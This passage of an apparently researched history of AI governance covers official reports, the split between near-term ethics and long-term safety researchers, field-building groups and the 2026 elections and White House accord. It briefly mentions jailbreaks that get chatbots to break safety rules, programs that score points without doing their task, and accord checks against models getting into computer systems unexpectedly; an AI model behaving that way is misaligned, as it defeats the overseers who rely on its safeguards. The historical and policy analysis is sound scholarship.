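The committee made no recommendation on autonomous weapons, despite hearing Moyes at length. The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission on 21 October, and the government replied in January 2017. The government never set up the commission in the form the MPs wanted, but in November 2017 it announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which had some of the same advisory duties but no particular remit for advanced AI.

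### The European Parliament

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and AI in January 2015, mainly to look at legal questions such as who pays when a robot causes harm. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, drafted the resulting report, which came out at the end of May 2016.

Delvaux proposed a European agency for robotics and AI, a register of advanced robots and compulsory insurance for their makers or owners. The idea that drew the most attention was that the most sophisticated autonomous robots might one day have the legal status of "electronic persons" and be responsible for damage they cause. This was one answer to the question of blame that Peter Asaro was studying with his FLI grant. Critics feared this status would let manufacturers escape responsibility, which is a good objection because a robot could only pay for damage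 with money people had given it.

Delvaux's draft also contained the most alarming warning in any of these documents, in a recital, one of the background clauses at the start of a resolution. It said that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades and that, if people did not prepare, this might threaten their ability to control what they had made and even the survival of the species. The European Parliament adopted the resolution in February 2017 by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. By then the members had shortened the recital to say only that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term.

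The resolution was a request to the European Commission, which alone can propose European laws. The Commission did not take up electronic personhood. The British MPs had listed Delvaux's draft among several efforts to write ethical rules for AI, including those of companies and an engineering association. They could not tell whether any of the people involved were learning from one another.

### How much room each document gave to advanced AI

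| Document | Space given to advanced AI | Position | Action proposed on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | About a page, plus two on tracking progress | Little effect on current policy | Watch for milestones; fund long-term research |
| White House research plan, October 2016 | A short passage | Self-improving systems may one day be possible | Research on confinement and learning human values |
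| House of Commons report, October 2016 | One paragraph of 99 | Experts disagree on when or whether | None specific to it |
| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | One recital | Possible threat to human control and survival | None specific to it |
| European Parliament resolution, February 2017 | Part of one recital | AI may surpass human intellect in the long term | None specific to it |

Officials' proposals did not match the strength of their language about the risk. Delvaux mentioned human survival but proposed insurance and registration, which would not address threats to it. The White House played the risk down but still asked its officials to track milestones. They could do this without first agreeing on whether superintelligence was coming, which would have been hard for 20 departments and agencies.

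## The separate community working on AI already in use

Officials in 2016 wrote mainly about driverless cars, drones, jobs and software that makes decisions about people, and so did most AI policy researchers. In 2017, Brundage estimated that less than 10% of AI policy work dealt with highly capable future systems. This was a guess. He introduced it with "We'd estimate" and gave no method, and any count would depend on whether work such as an article about drone insurance belongs to AI policy. But he knew the field well, and he thought that work on near-term issues was also growing faster.

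Brundage defined short-term issues as those society was already dealing with, such as liability for driverless cars, biased algorithms, automated surveillance and fairly small job losses. Long-term issues were those that would arise only, or mostly, once AI was much more advanced. He admitted that the distinction was "not very solid", since advanced AI might arrive sooner than many people expected.

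### Lawyers and robots

The lawyers had been meeting since 2012, when Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami founded the We Robot conference with two other law professors, Ryan Calo and Ian Kerr. Miami New Times' *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012) illustrated the conference's subject by asking whether the police, the manufacturer or the programmers are to blame if a police robot mistakes an innocent teenager for a fugitive and shoots.

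Froomkin had watched technology outpace the law on the internet. He told a reporter for KALW's *Keeping Robots In Line With The Law* (2014) that by the time lawyers get involved, "the standards are already baked". FHI and CSER gave much the same reason for starting early on superintelligence, but the machines that concerned Froomkin were at most a few years away.

More than 120 people attended We Robot in 2014, according to the University of Miami's *We Robot 2014 Conference Focuses on Legal and Policy Issues* (2014), whereas 79 are named in the group photograph from Puerto Rico. In the 2016 programme, each paper had about 75 minutes and a discussant from another institution, in one case the White House science office, according to the University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’*. Anyone could read the papers afterwards, while much of the analysis of advanced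 AI was still in private Google Docs. The conference was still running in 2026, according to net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026).

In the group's best-known proposal, *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, Calo (2014) argued that robots raise three problems that ordinary computers mostly do not. First, robots can injure people. A user generally cannot sue a software company when a word processor loses a document, but the company loses that protection when a software fault breaks someone's leg. Second, robots behave in useful ways that nobody predicted, which creates the liability gap that Scherer also described. Third, people respond to robots as if they were alive, and soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save a robot.

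American agencies were dealing with these problems separately and making avoidable mistakes. Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars used a definition so broad that it covered ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to replace it. Calo wanted a small commission of engineers and legal experts that would fund research, advise agencies and legislators, and file briefs in court cases. It would not make rules, at least at first. He thought a general enforcement body would be "deeply inadvisable" at that stage.

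Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* questioned whether an advisory commission would stay advisory. This was a fair concern, because Calo wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate robotics. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) criticised him for overlooking existing federal programmes. Calo had considered giving the job to existing bodies such as the White House science office, but thought that dividing the expertise among them would make less sense as robots became more common. Congress never created the commission.

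### Social scientists, engineers and companies

Data & Society, a New York research institute founded in 2014, studied how automation affects the people around it. Its researcher Madeleine Elish presented the idea of a "moral crumple zone" at We Robot in 2016. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A rule that keeps a human "in the loop" may therefore protect the manufacturer more than the public.

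AI Now began with the White House's July 2016 workshop in New York, led by Kate Crawford of Microsoft and Meredith Whittaker of Google. It gathered specialists on health care, labour, inequality and ethics, and published recommendations. The title of its first report limits the subject to AI's effects "in the Near-Term". Computer scientists who studied unfair algorithms had been holding their own workshop since 2014, and it became a conference in 2018.

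The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, ran its ethics initiative through volunteer committees that drafted guidelines and technical standards. The initiative focused less strictly on near-term issues than the others did. Its first draft guidelines, from December 2016, include a chapter on general AI and superintelligence by a committee whose chairs came from MIRI and FLI.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 to discuss good practice among themselves and with outside groups. Brundage expected it to help build consensus but could not tell whether it would do much research. The partnership could reach the people who built AI more easily than a law conference could, but its founders had a commercial interest in voluntary rules.

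### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's talks with Open Philanthropy

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights non-profit, had about 70 staff in 2015, more than any of the institutes working on advanced AI. Its chief computer scientist, Peter Eckersley, spoke to Open Philanthropy three times in 2015 and 2016. The published notes are one of the few records of contact between the two communities.

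The first talk, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), starts with surveillance. EFF wanted a court to stop the National Security Agency from using machine learning to pick the email accounts for which it would seek warrants. Most of EFF's budget went on lawsuits like this, but it also put pressure on companies. In the year after Edward Snowden's leaks, it published scorecards of which email providers encrypted the mail they exchanged. The share that did so rose from about one third to two thirds, and no one working on superintelligence had a comparable result. Eckersley thought the campaign had helped, and engineers at several large providers thanked EFF for it.

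The conversation then turned to AI decades in the future. Eckersley worried that a few large companies might gain too much power by developing AI privately. He said opening up the work might help, but one would have to weigh that against the downsides. Bostrom examined the same trade-off a year later in his paper on openness.

Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015) discusses which security research would matter for much more capable AI. Eckersley predicted that attackers would manipulate AI systems much as con artists manipulate people. This is a good description of the "jailbreaks" now used to get chatbots to break their safety rules. He saw less that was new in drones, a common topic in near-term policy. He thought police drones mostly extended old worries about surveillance cameras, and military drones extended worries about bombing.

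A year later Open Philanthropy asked Eckersley and his colleague Jeremy Gillula how it could support policy work on the long-term outcomes of AI. They estimated that an AI company would need about ten years to build adequate defences against expert thieves, and suggested a kind of constitution to limit the power of whoever owned advanced AI. They also recommended legal scholars who had spoken at a University of Washington workshop, probably the one the White House had held two days earlier. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley and Dr. Jeremy Gillula* (2016) records that EFF considered AI safety "an experimental area" but would take on some questions under contract.

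That November Open Philanthropy recommended a $199,000 grant to EFF for work led by Eckersley on policy questions about AI progress, according to Open Philanthropy's *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts* (2016). In 2018 he co-wrote a report on the malicious use of AI with Brundage and Helen Toner, who had taken part for Open Philanthropy in the 2016 conversation. By that October he had also worked with the Partnership on AI, according to Rationally Speaking's *Tough choices on privacy and artificial intelligence* (2018). The contact was productive, but it depended heavily on Eckersley, whose interests were unusually wide.

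### Why the two communities stayed apart

Lawyers, sociologists and specialists in fairness could build careers on near-term questions. Philosophers and mathematicians were prominent in the work on advanced AI, and most of its money came from a few donors worried about catastrophe. Each side went to its own conferences and published for its own colleagues. *AI Landscape*, a public list from about 2017 of AI policy topics and people, describes superintelligence as worth considering but "still science-fiction", and puts Bostrom and a CSER workshop under the heading "AI Doomsday Planning".

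The two sides also disagreed about evidence. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest that researchers differ in how much uncertainty they will accept before they act, and in what they count as a reason to worry. For example, when a program finds a way to score points without doing its task, one researcher sees a small version of the paperclip factory, while another sees only a bug in today's software. More data about the bug would not settle this, because they disagree about whether it can be used to predict how future machines will behave.

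They also saw harm differently. Suppose a court uses software that wrongly rates black defendants as more likely to reoffend. A safety researcher might say that its makers gave it the wrong objective, such as predicting arrests instead of crimes. An ethics researcher would also ask how past policing shaped the data, whether defendants can appeal, and whether the court should use such software at all. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) summarizes this as the difference between treating alignment as a problem of control and as a problem of justice.

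Cooperation was easier on autonomous weapons and liability, because nobody had to take a view on superintelligence first. Calo joined the lawyers' discussion at the Puerto Rico conference. Roff, Asaro and Wallach won FLI grants, and *AI Landscape* lists all three as experts on weapons. Asaro's project on liability would also have suited the We Robot conference.

### Whether distant risks were a distraction

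By 2016 some of the disagreement was hostile. Crawford, quoted in Baum (2016), called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The argument is that money, talent and public attention are limited, so devoting them to a disaster that may never happen leaves less for people AI is already harming, many of whom are poor or from minorities, and keeps postponing justice for them.

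Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) report in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that some people working on long-term risks replied that those risks were far more serious than any near-term concern. A society can find and correct a biased hiring program, even one that has done serious damage, but human extinction would be permanent. And with so few people working on extinction risk, one more researcher would probably make more difference there.

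Little evidence from 2015 and 2016 supports the distraction argument about money or official attention. AI safety had little money, and the donors who cared most about extinction would probably not have funded research on biased algorithms instead. The official reports of 2016 gave advanced AI very little space. The argument is stronger for the press, which covered Musk and Hawking at length. It also becomes stronger as governments take catastrophic risk more seriously, because officials have limited time.

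The argument for working on the problem with the largest stakes also has a gap, because large stakes justify the work only if it can change the outcome. In 2017 even Brundage thought the field had few good proposals to promote. He acknowledged that people who work on an existing problem can be surer that it is real and that their work is helping. Someone could therefore accept everything Bostrom wrote about the danger and still reasonably choose to work on police software.

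### Proposals for cooperation

Seth Baum, whose institute belonged to the long-term side, tried early on to reconcile the two sides. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he argued that the important division was between people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who care about its effects on society. The second group, whether they worried about the near term or the long term, could persuade more AI researchers to care about those effects, and could support technical research and policies that help in both periods.

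In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh appealed to each side's self-interest. Policies and collaborations for current AI may shape what happens with advanced AI, so the long-term side should care about them. The near-term side could use the long-term side's forecasting and contingency planning. Ó hÉigeartaigh ran CSER, so this invitation also came from the long-term side.

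Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels caused confusion because they combine several questions: how capable the AI is, how long its effects last, and how certain and extreme those effects are. The answers can vary independently. For example, a government could use fairly simple face recognition, a near-term technology, to entrench a dictatorship for generations.

Stix and Maas made the most practical suggestion, which was for the two sides to seek "incompletely theorized agreements." In such an agreement, an idea from constitutional law, people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Countries with very different philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights this way. In AI, both sides might want researchers to think about misuse before publishing a language model, one because of disinformation and the other because of the eventual release of something far more dangerous.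 Stix and Maas proposed similar agreements on military AI, the integrity of public debate, and protection from surveillance and manipulation.

They also explained how such an agreement could fail. It might collapse when AI changes and the underlying disagreement starts to matter, or it might end a debate that would have led to a better policy. It might also produce only a vague principle, such as "develop AI responsibly", that commits nobody to anything. Military AI is their best example because the two sides had already worked together on it, but the British and American governments still resisted new rules. A joint proposal is harder to dismiss as one faction's concern, but governments can still have their own reasons to reject it.

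### The division in 2025 and 2026

The proposals have changed little about how researchers work. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. After five steps from co-author to co-author, only 16.9% of pairs from opposite camps were connected, compared with 21.5% when the camp labels were random.

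The split is real but probably less complete than it appears from the first figure. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. That share may overstate the mixing, since a single keyword could put someone in the mixed group. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels, so this concentration is mostly typical of research networks in general.

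*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) examines what papers in each field say about the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model score 3,536 papers published up to July 2025 and checked a sample of the scores themselves.

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Does not engage with it | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Rejects its framing | 1.5% | 0.3% |
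| Includes its concerns without discussing the tension | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Discusses the tension and tries to connect the two | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, which seems too strong for many of these papers. Someone who writes about faulty sensor data may have no reason to mention the dispute. Open hostility is rare in both fields, though ethics papers are over four times as likely to show it. Both the hostile papers and the bridging ones often discuss how to train AI on human values. The bridging papers apply safety techniques to the question of whose values a system should follow, while the hostile ones express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target.

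Timing no longer separates the two sides as it did in 2015. Safety researchers now study problems with products already on sale, such as jailbreaks and chatbots that flatter their users, and ethics researchers have started to publish on jailbreaks too. The two sides now differ mostly in subject and method, and Roytburg and Miller think this division has spread to policy. They complain that the International AI Safety Report of January 2025 largely neglects bias, which is a little unfair because the report has a section on it. They have a stronger case when they say that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risks. Even the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which exists partly to bring the fields together, still tends to put their topics in separate tracks when it invites papers.

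## How the community grew from 2016 to 2026

At most a few dozen people worked on the long-term side of this divide in 2015. Ten years later, several hundred did, and campaigners who shared some of its aims were spending tens of millions of dollars on American elections. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Dafoe described an early stage of this growth. He said that an interest in AI safety had been almost a secret at the Puerto Rico conference. In one story, a doctoral student and supervisor met there without having realised that they shared this interest. By FLI's conference at Asilomar in January 2017, technical safety had research agendas and staff at leading laboratories. Several people at Asilomar remarked that AI strategy was now at the stage technical safety had been at two years earlier.

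### Research groups

Dafoe was a political scientist at Yale who had studied the causes of war. The group he and Carrick Flynn set up in 2016 became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), still within FHI, and had almost a dozen members by 2018.

That August Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda. He defined the field as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. He divided the work into three parts:

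- the technical landscape, which covers what AI will be able to do, how soon, and how hard it will be to make safe;
- AI politics, or how companies, governments and the public will pursue their own interests;
- ideal governance, or what institutions these groups should build if they manage to cooperate.

To make the problem concrete, Dafoe asked readers to imagine that in a year's time a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities within 6 to 24 months. The abilities might include cyber operations, persuasion or AI research, and nobody would know which would come first or how several modest ones might combine. He asked what researchers should be able to tell the laboratory and its government by then.

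Dafoe's agenda did some of what Flynn had called disentanglement. An expert on nuclear stability, for example, could study whether AI might give a great power an incentive to start a preventive war without first forming a view on superintelligence. But Dafoe did not rank the questions, because he thought researchers should specialise according to their skills and interests. The agenda would therefore have given little help to a funder who could support only one project.

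The Future of Humanity Institute was recruiting more widely by 2019 than it had in 2015. For its governance team, it wanted people from any of ten disciplines, including history, sociology and law, and welcomed policymaking experience. Its most junior research post required only a first degree, whereas in 2015 candidates "normally" needed a doctorate. The team had also added a fourth area of research, on policies that governments and companies could pursue immediately.

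Washington think tanks treated AI as a national security issue. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) set up a task force in 2018 led by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and the computer scientist Andrew Moore. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy who also commented on Dafoe's agenda, argued in a CNAS report that year that militaries pursuing technological superiority also take on more risk of accidents and loss of control.

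Pentagon officials would listen to people like these, but talking about AI as a contest between nations was also risky. Dafoe cited Vladimir Putin's remark in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Putin said it off the cuff while praising students' science projects at a televised event, and newspapers reported it widely. An arms race can start simply because each side believes the other is racing, so Dafoe thought careless talk about one could help cause it.

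The largest new group was Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In January 2019, Open Philanthropy granted it $55 million over five years, or $11 million a year. FLI's 2015 grant for the Strategic AI Research Centre was $500,000 a year. CSET's first director was Jason Matheny, and its staff included data scientists, translators of Chinese documents and people who had worked in government.

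Flynn had advised against specific proposals in 2017, but by 2020 he and Saif Khan of CSET were arguing that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China. The American government imposed such restrictions in October 2022. By then both Matheny and Khan had worked in the White House, so CSET's research had a direct route to the officials responsible. The government also had military and commercial reasons for the restrictions, and nobody has shown what it would have done without CSET.

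GovAI became independent of Oxford in 2021. Its recent work is far more concrete than its early papers, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Amelia Michael found little difference between the cost of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States and in the United Arab Emirates. Luca Righetti estimated that the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone bioterrorist would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI increased the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helped them plan an attack. This would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion in damage.

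FHI and its partners had tried something similar in their 2014 brief, starting from a conference poll on catastrophes in general. Righetti used historical cases and expert judgement to estimate each step of one scenario separately, so critics can dispute individual steps. Eleven reviewers reached similar medians, though all were very uncertain.

### Policy teams inside AI companies

In 2018 Miles Brundage left FHI for OpenAI, where he joined a policy team under Jack Clark, a former journalist, and worked with the philosopher Amanda Askell. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly coherent text, but withheld the full version because people might misuse it. The three explained the decision the same day in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*.

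Other researchers had withheld models before. Brundage said OpenAI differed by publicly giving misuse as its reason, in the hope of starting a debate and setting an example for other laboratories. Clark compared the company to a lawnmower manufacturer that begins its advertising by admitting that the mower leaks a little oil. Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

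This was an early attempt to act on Bostrom's doubts about openness, made when a mistake would do little harm. It's hard to say whether it set a lasting example. Several leading companies later stopped releasing their best models for anyone to download, but by then they also had a commercial reason to keep them private.

Clark spent perhaps half his time explaining AI to officials. He said most companies sent people who understood politics to talk to governments, while those who understood the technology stayed at head office, so neither group learned enough from the other. Congressional staff kept asking him for things to read. He recommended that newcomers start newsletters on narrow topics in AI policy, and admitted he was biased because he wrote one.

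Working at a company also changed Brundage's view of the field. He had helped popularise the distinction between short-term and long-term issues, but now called it "super overblown". AI seemed to be progressing gradually, and the same companies and governments would have to deal with both kinds of issue, possibly with the same policies.

A policy team can influence a company only as far as its leaders allow. Clark and Askell left for Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021. Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, partly because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. By 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of the main donors to a campaign against strict AI regulation. He had planned to give it a second $25 million but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected strongly, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make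 Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The employees probably had more influence on that decision than any policy paper.

### Fellowships, courses and government placements

Dafoe told Wiblin that his group was struggling to build a career pipeline, but GovAI now runs one of the largest. Its seasonal fellows spend three months on a supervised research project and attend seminars on the field. GovAI took 81 fellows in 2025 (74 by its director's count), more than twice as many as in 2024, and ran a group in Washington as well as London for the first time. Applications rose from 9,700 to 18,000, so fewer than one in 200 applicants got a place.

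About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. Most of the others are studying, doing temporary work or working in other fields, including technical safety. The 60% figure doesn't measure the fellowship's effect, because a programme this selective probably admits many people who would have found such jobs anyway.

In 2025 GovAI also supported 15 research scholars for a year each, and 16 people completed its twelve-week, part-time online course. It also lent staff to Britain's science and technology department and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In 2026 it planned a round of the course for congressional and executive branch staff, and was testing a fellowship track for people with experience in communications, advocacy, fundraising or management. That track would help with the shortage of managers and administrators that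 Flynn complained about in 2017.

Many other organisations now train people for this work. By spring 2026 there were probably 15 to 20 fellowships in AI governance and policy, with several hundred graduates a year. BlueDot Impact, a British non-profit, teaches AI governance online to people who may never have met anyone in the field. In Washington, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has used money from Open Philanthropy to place fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks since the early 2020s. This arrangement soon drew criticism.

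These programmes removed some of the obstacles that kept the field small in 2015. A political scientist curious about AI can now try the work for three months on a stipend, with a supervisor who knows the subject. Experienced people are still scarce. Several fellowships have admitted fewer people than they had room for, which suggests that a large number of applicants doesn't always include enough suitable ones.

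### From ChatGPT to government institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and politicians could try a capable AI system for themselves. In March 2023, FLI published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. FLI had asked nothing of governments in its 2015 letter, but now it called on them to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

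No leading laboratory paused. But in May, Demis Hassabis, Sam Altman and Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

In 2016, a committee of British MPs gave general AI one paragraph in a 99-paragraph report. The British government held the first major intergovernmental meeting on the most capable AI systems at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that such systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

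Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at the meeting, and the American government set up its own within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The new names reflected a shift in political priorities. Both bodies still test new models, usually with the developers' agreement, but neither can forbid a release.

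The institutes gave researchers government jobs devoted to the risks of advanced AI. Hardly any such jobs existed in 2015. Jade Leung, who said in 2018 that FHI had no robust policy recommendations for the near term, is now chief technology officer of the British institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In November 2025 she spoke at a GovAI event on the two years since Bletchley, alongside the minister for AI.

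The European Commission proposed an AI Act in 2021, based largely on product safety and fundamental rights. FLI lobbied from that year for the Act to cover general-purpose models, but legislators wrote most of the rules for them only after ChatGPT appeared. GovAI's Markus Anderljung then served as a vice-chair in drafting the code of practice that explains how companies can comply with those rules.

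Campaign groups also appeared, without waiting for researchers to agree on a strategy. PauseAI started in 2023 to demand a halt to the development of more powerful systems, and ControlAI started the same year to lobby legislators. In 2024, MIRI turned from mathematics to policy and public communication.

### The elections and the White House accord of 2026

American campaigners then moved into elections. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded the main pro-safety group, Public First. Anthropic gave it $40 million in 2026, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, wanted light federal regulation and had money from Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Leading the Future had received no new donations in the third quarter,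 according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

Spending figures vary by source. Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million, and NDTV Profit reported at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, used election filings up to 6 November and counted $44.4 million in spending by safety and populist groups and $27.9 million by the technology industry's side. Her figures cover only independent spending for or against candidates, which probably explains much of the difference between the sources. On either count, the groups that favoured regulation spent more.

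What the groups got for their money is less clear. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates backed by Public First won, as did 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. But many of Leading the Future's candidates had safe seats and little record on AI, and some of those it backed have since called for federal safeguards. Public First's winners included Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most sweeping state laws on AI. Public First's most expensive loss was in a New York primary, where it spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, the author of that state's AI law. Bores lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him.

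Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that the safety groups had "won big" and the industry's groups had failed. He wrote that Leading the Future had lost its only competitive race, in South Carolina, but it had also backed the Republican in a close contest in Mississippi. His account of the effect on Congress is better supported. Members now have less reason to fear the industry's money, and Democrats will have large majorities from January. Hashim expects a law requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved in the first few months of 2027.

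That forecast may be too optimistic. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature, and he thought the Democrats might end up with only 56 seats. Hashim also doubted that AI had decided many votes outside local races. Gage, however, quotes an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both can be true, because voters may care about AI and still choose the party they would have chosen anyway.

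Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, claimed in *Statement* that the results were a victory for what he called the "pro-human movement". In 2015, volunteers did nearly all of FLI's work.

Meanwhile, in late September, Trump and the heads of leading AI companies had agreed to an accord, and in December White House officials met six of the signatories to set deadlines. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the six as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. The companies are also to announce how they will check that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then an independent committee of each company's board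 should have met to review compliance.

The companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so lenient auditors may find it easier to get work. How useful the audits are will depend largely on the standards and on whether anyone outside the companies sees the results. Researchers had already done some relevant work. In 2025 GovAI studied how outsiders could review whether AI companies follow their own safety policies, and Brundage had founded a non-profit to promote independent audits. In 2017 Brundage had found that the field lacked specific proposals, and it now has them, at least on auditing.

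### How many people and how much money

Estimates of the field's size are still rough. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 people in January 2023. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives about 1,100 for September 2025. Roughly 500 of them were in non-technical work such as governance research, civil service jobs and campaigning, up from 100 in 2022. Its analyst searched for organisations online, partly with an AI tool, then visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff worked on safety.

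The count has errors in both directions. A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on advanced AI. The count also left out Anthropic's policy staff and academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. An independent sign of growth is that more than 300 researchers now list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar, up from 45 in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Some of them may just have adopted a newly popular term.

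An earlier version of the list covers 45 non-technical organisations and includes the year each started this work. The breakdown below groups their 2025 staff by that year.

| Started | Organisations | Estimated staff in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 or earlier | 6 | 49 |
| 2016 to 2022 | 19 | 245 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 20 | 195 |
| Total | 45 | 489 |

The first row is not a headcount for 2015. Ten of the 49 people work at FLI and another ten at DeepMind, which was still looking for a policy researcher in 2017. FHI, which employed more policy researchers on advanced AI than anyone else in 2015, is missing from the non-technical list. The total is also not comparable to Andrew Critch's twelve names from that winter, because the newer list includes campaigners, officials and the near-term researchers at AI Now.

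GovAI is a fairer comparison because it grew out of the group that Dafoe and Flynn started. That group had 11 research members at the end of 2016. At the end of 2025, GovAI had 17 people on its research team and 40 full-time staff in total, including visiting scholars, managers and administrators. It spent $11.9 million that year, nearly twice as much as in 2024 and about eight times Sebastian Farquhar's estimate for all AI strategy work in 2016. The spending comparison with 2016 is imperfect because Farquhar excluded near-term policy, and GovAI now does some. Still, the budget grew much faster than the number of researchers. Some of the extra money went on training other people and on offices, including the one-off cost of fitting out new premises in London.

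Nobody publishes a reliable total for spending on AI governance. The *ai safety funder bulletin* collects figures from individual donors, mostly without separating governance from technical research. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. Its running total then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The bulletin doubles that increase to estimate about $354 million for 2026. This assumes the second half of the year will match the first, and one large gift could easily make that wrong. The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

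Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave away around $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, but it does not publish every AI safety grant, so no one can repeat Farquhar's calculation from donors' figures. Money for AI safety has clearly grown many times over since 2015, but the share that goes to governance is unknown.

### Where the early members went

The careers of five people from the early group show how widely it spread.

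| Person | Around 2015 or 2016 | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Doctoral student, then policy fellow at FHI | OpenAI, 2018 to 2024; founder of an institute for AI auditing |
| Jason Matheny | Director of IARPA | First director of CSET, 2019; White House, 2021; head of the RAND Corporation from 2022 |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy | CSET from 2019, now its interim executive director; OpenAI's board, 2021 to 2023 |
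| Allan Dafoe | Political scientist at Yale | Head of GovAI; DeepMind from 2021 |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | FHI and CSER | Research professor at Cambridge, in charge of a programme on AI's future |

Because there were so few people early on, each could move into several kinds of organisation as new posts opened. Matheny went in seven years from an intelligence agency to a university, the White House and then a large research institute. Ben Garfinkel, who commented on Flynn's draft in 2017, now runs GovAI, and Toner and Ó hÉigeartaigh sit on its board.

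A senior post did not always bring as much power as it seemed to. In November 2023 Toner and three other directors of OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. The board had the legal authority to do so, but most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Toner lost her seat on the board.

These five are among the most successful members of the early group, so their careers are not typical. Flynn ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 and lost the Democratic primary. Others left the field or took jobs that attracted no attention.

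### What caused the growth

Before ChatGPT, much of the growth came from deliberate field-building. Few voters or companies were asking for research on advanced AI when Open Philanthropy paid for CSET, and Garfinkel describes the best systems of GovAI's early days as "more or less toys". Without donors who planned for the long term, there would probably have been far fewer jobs for people like Toner.

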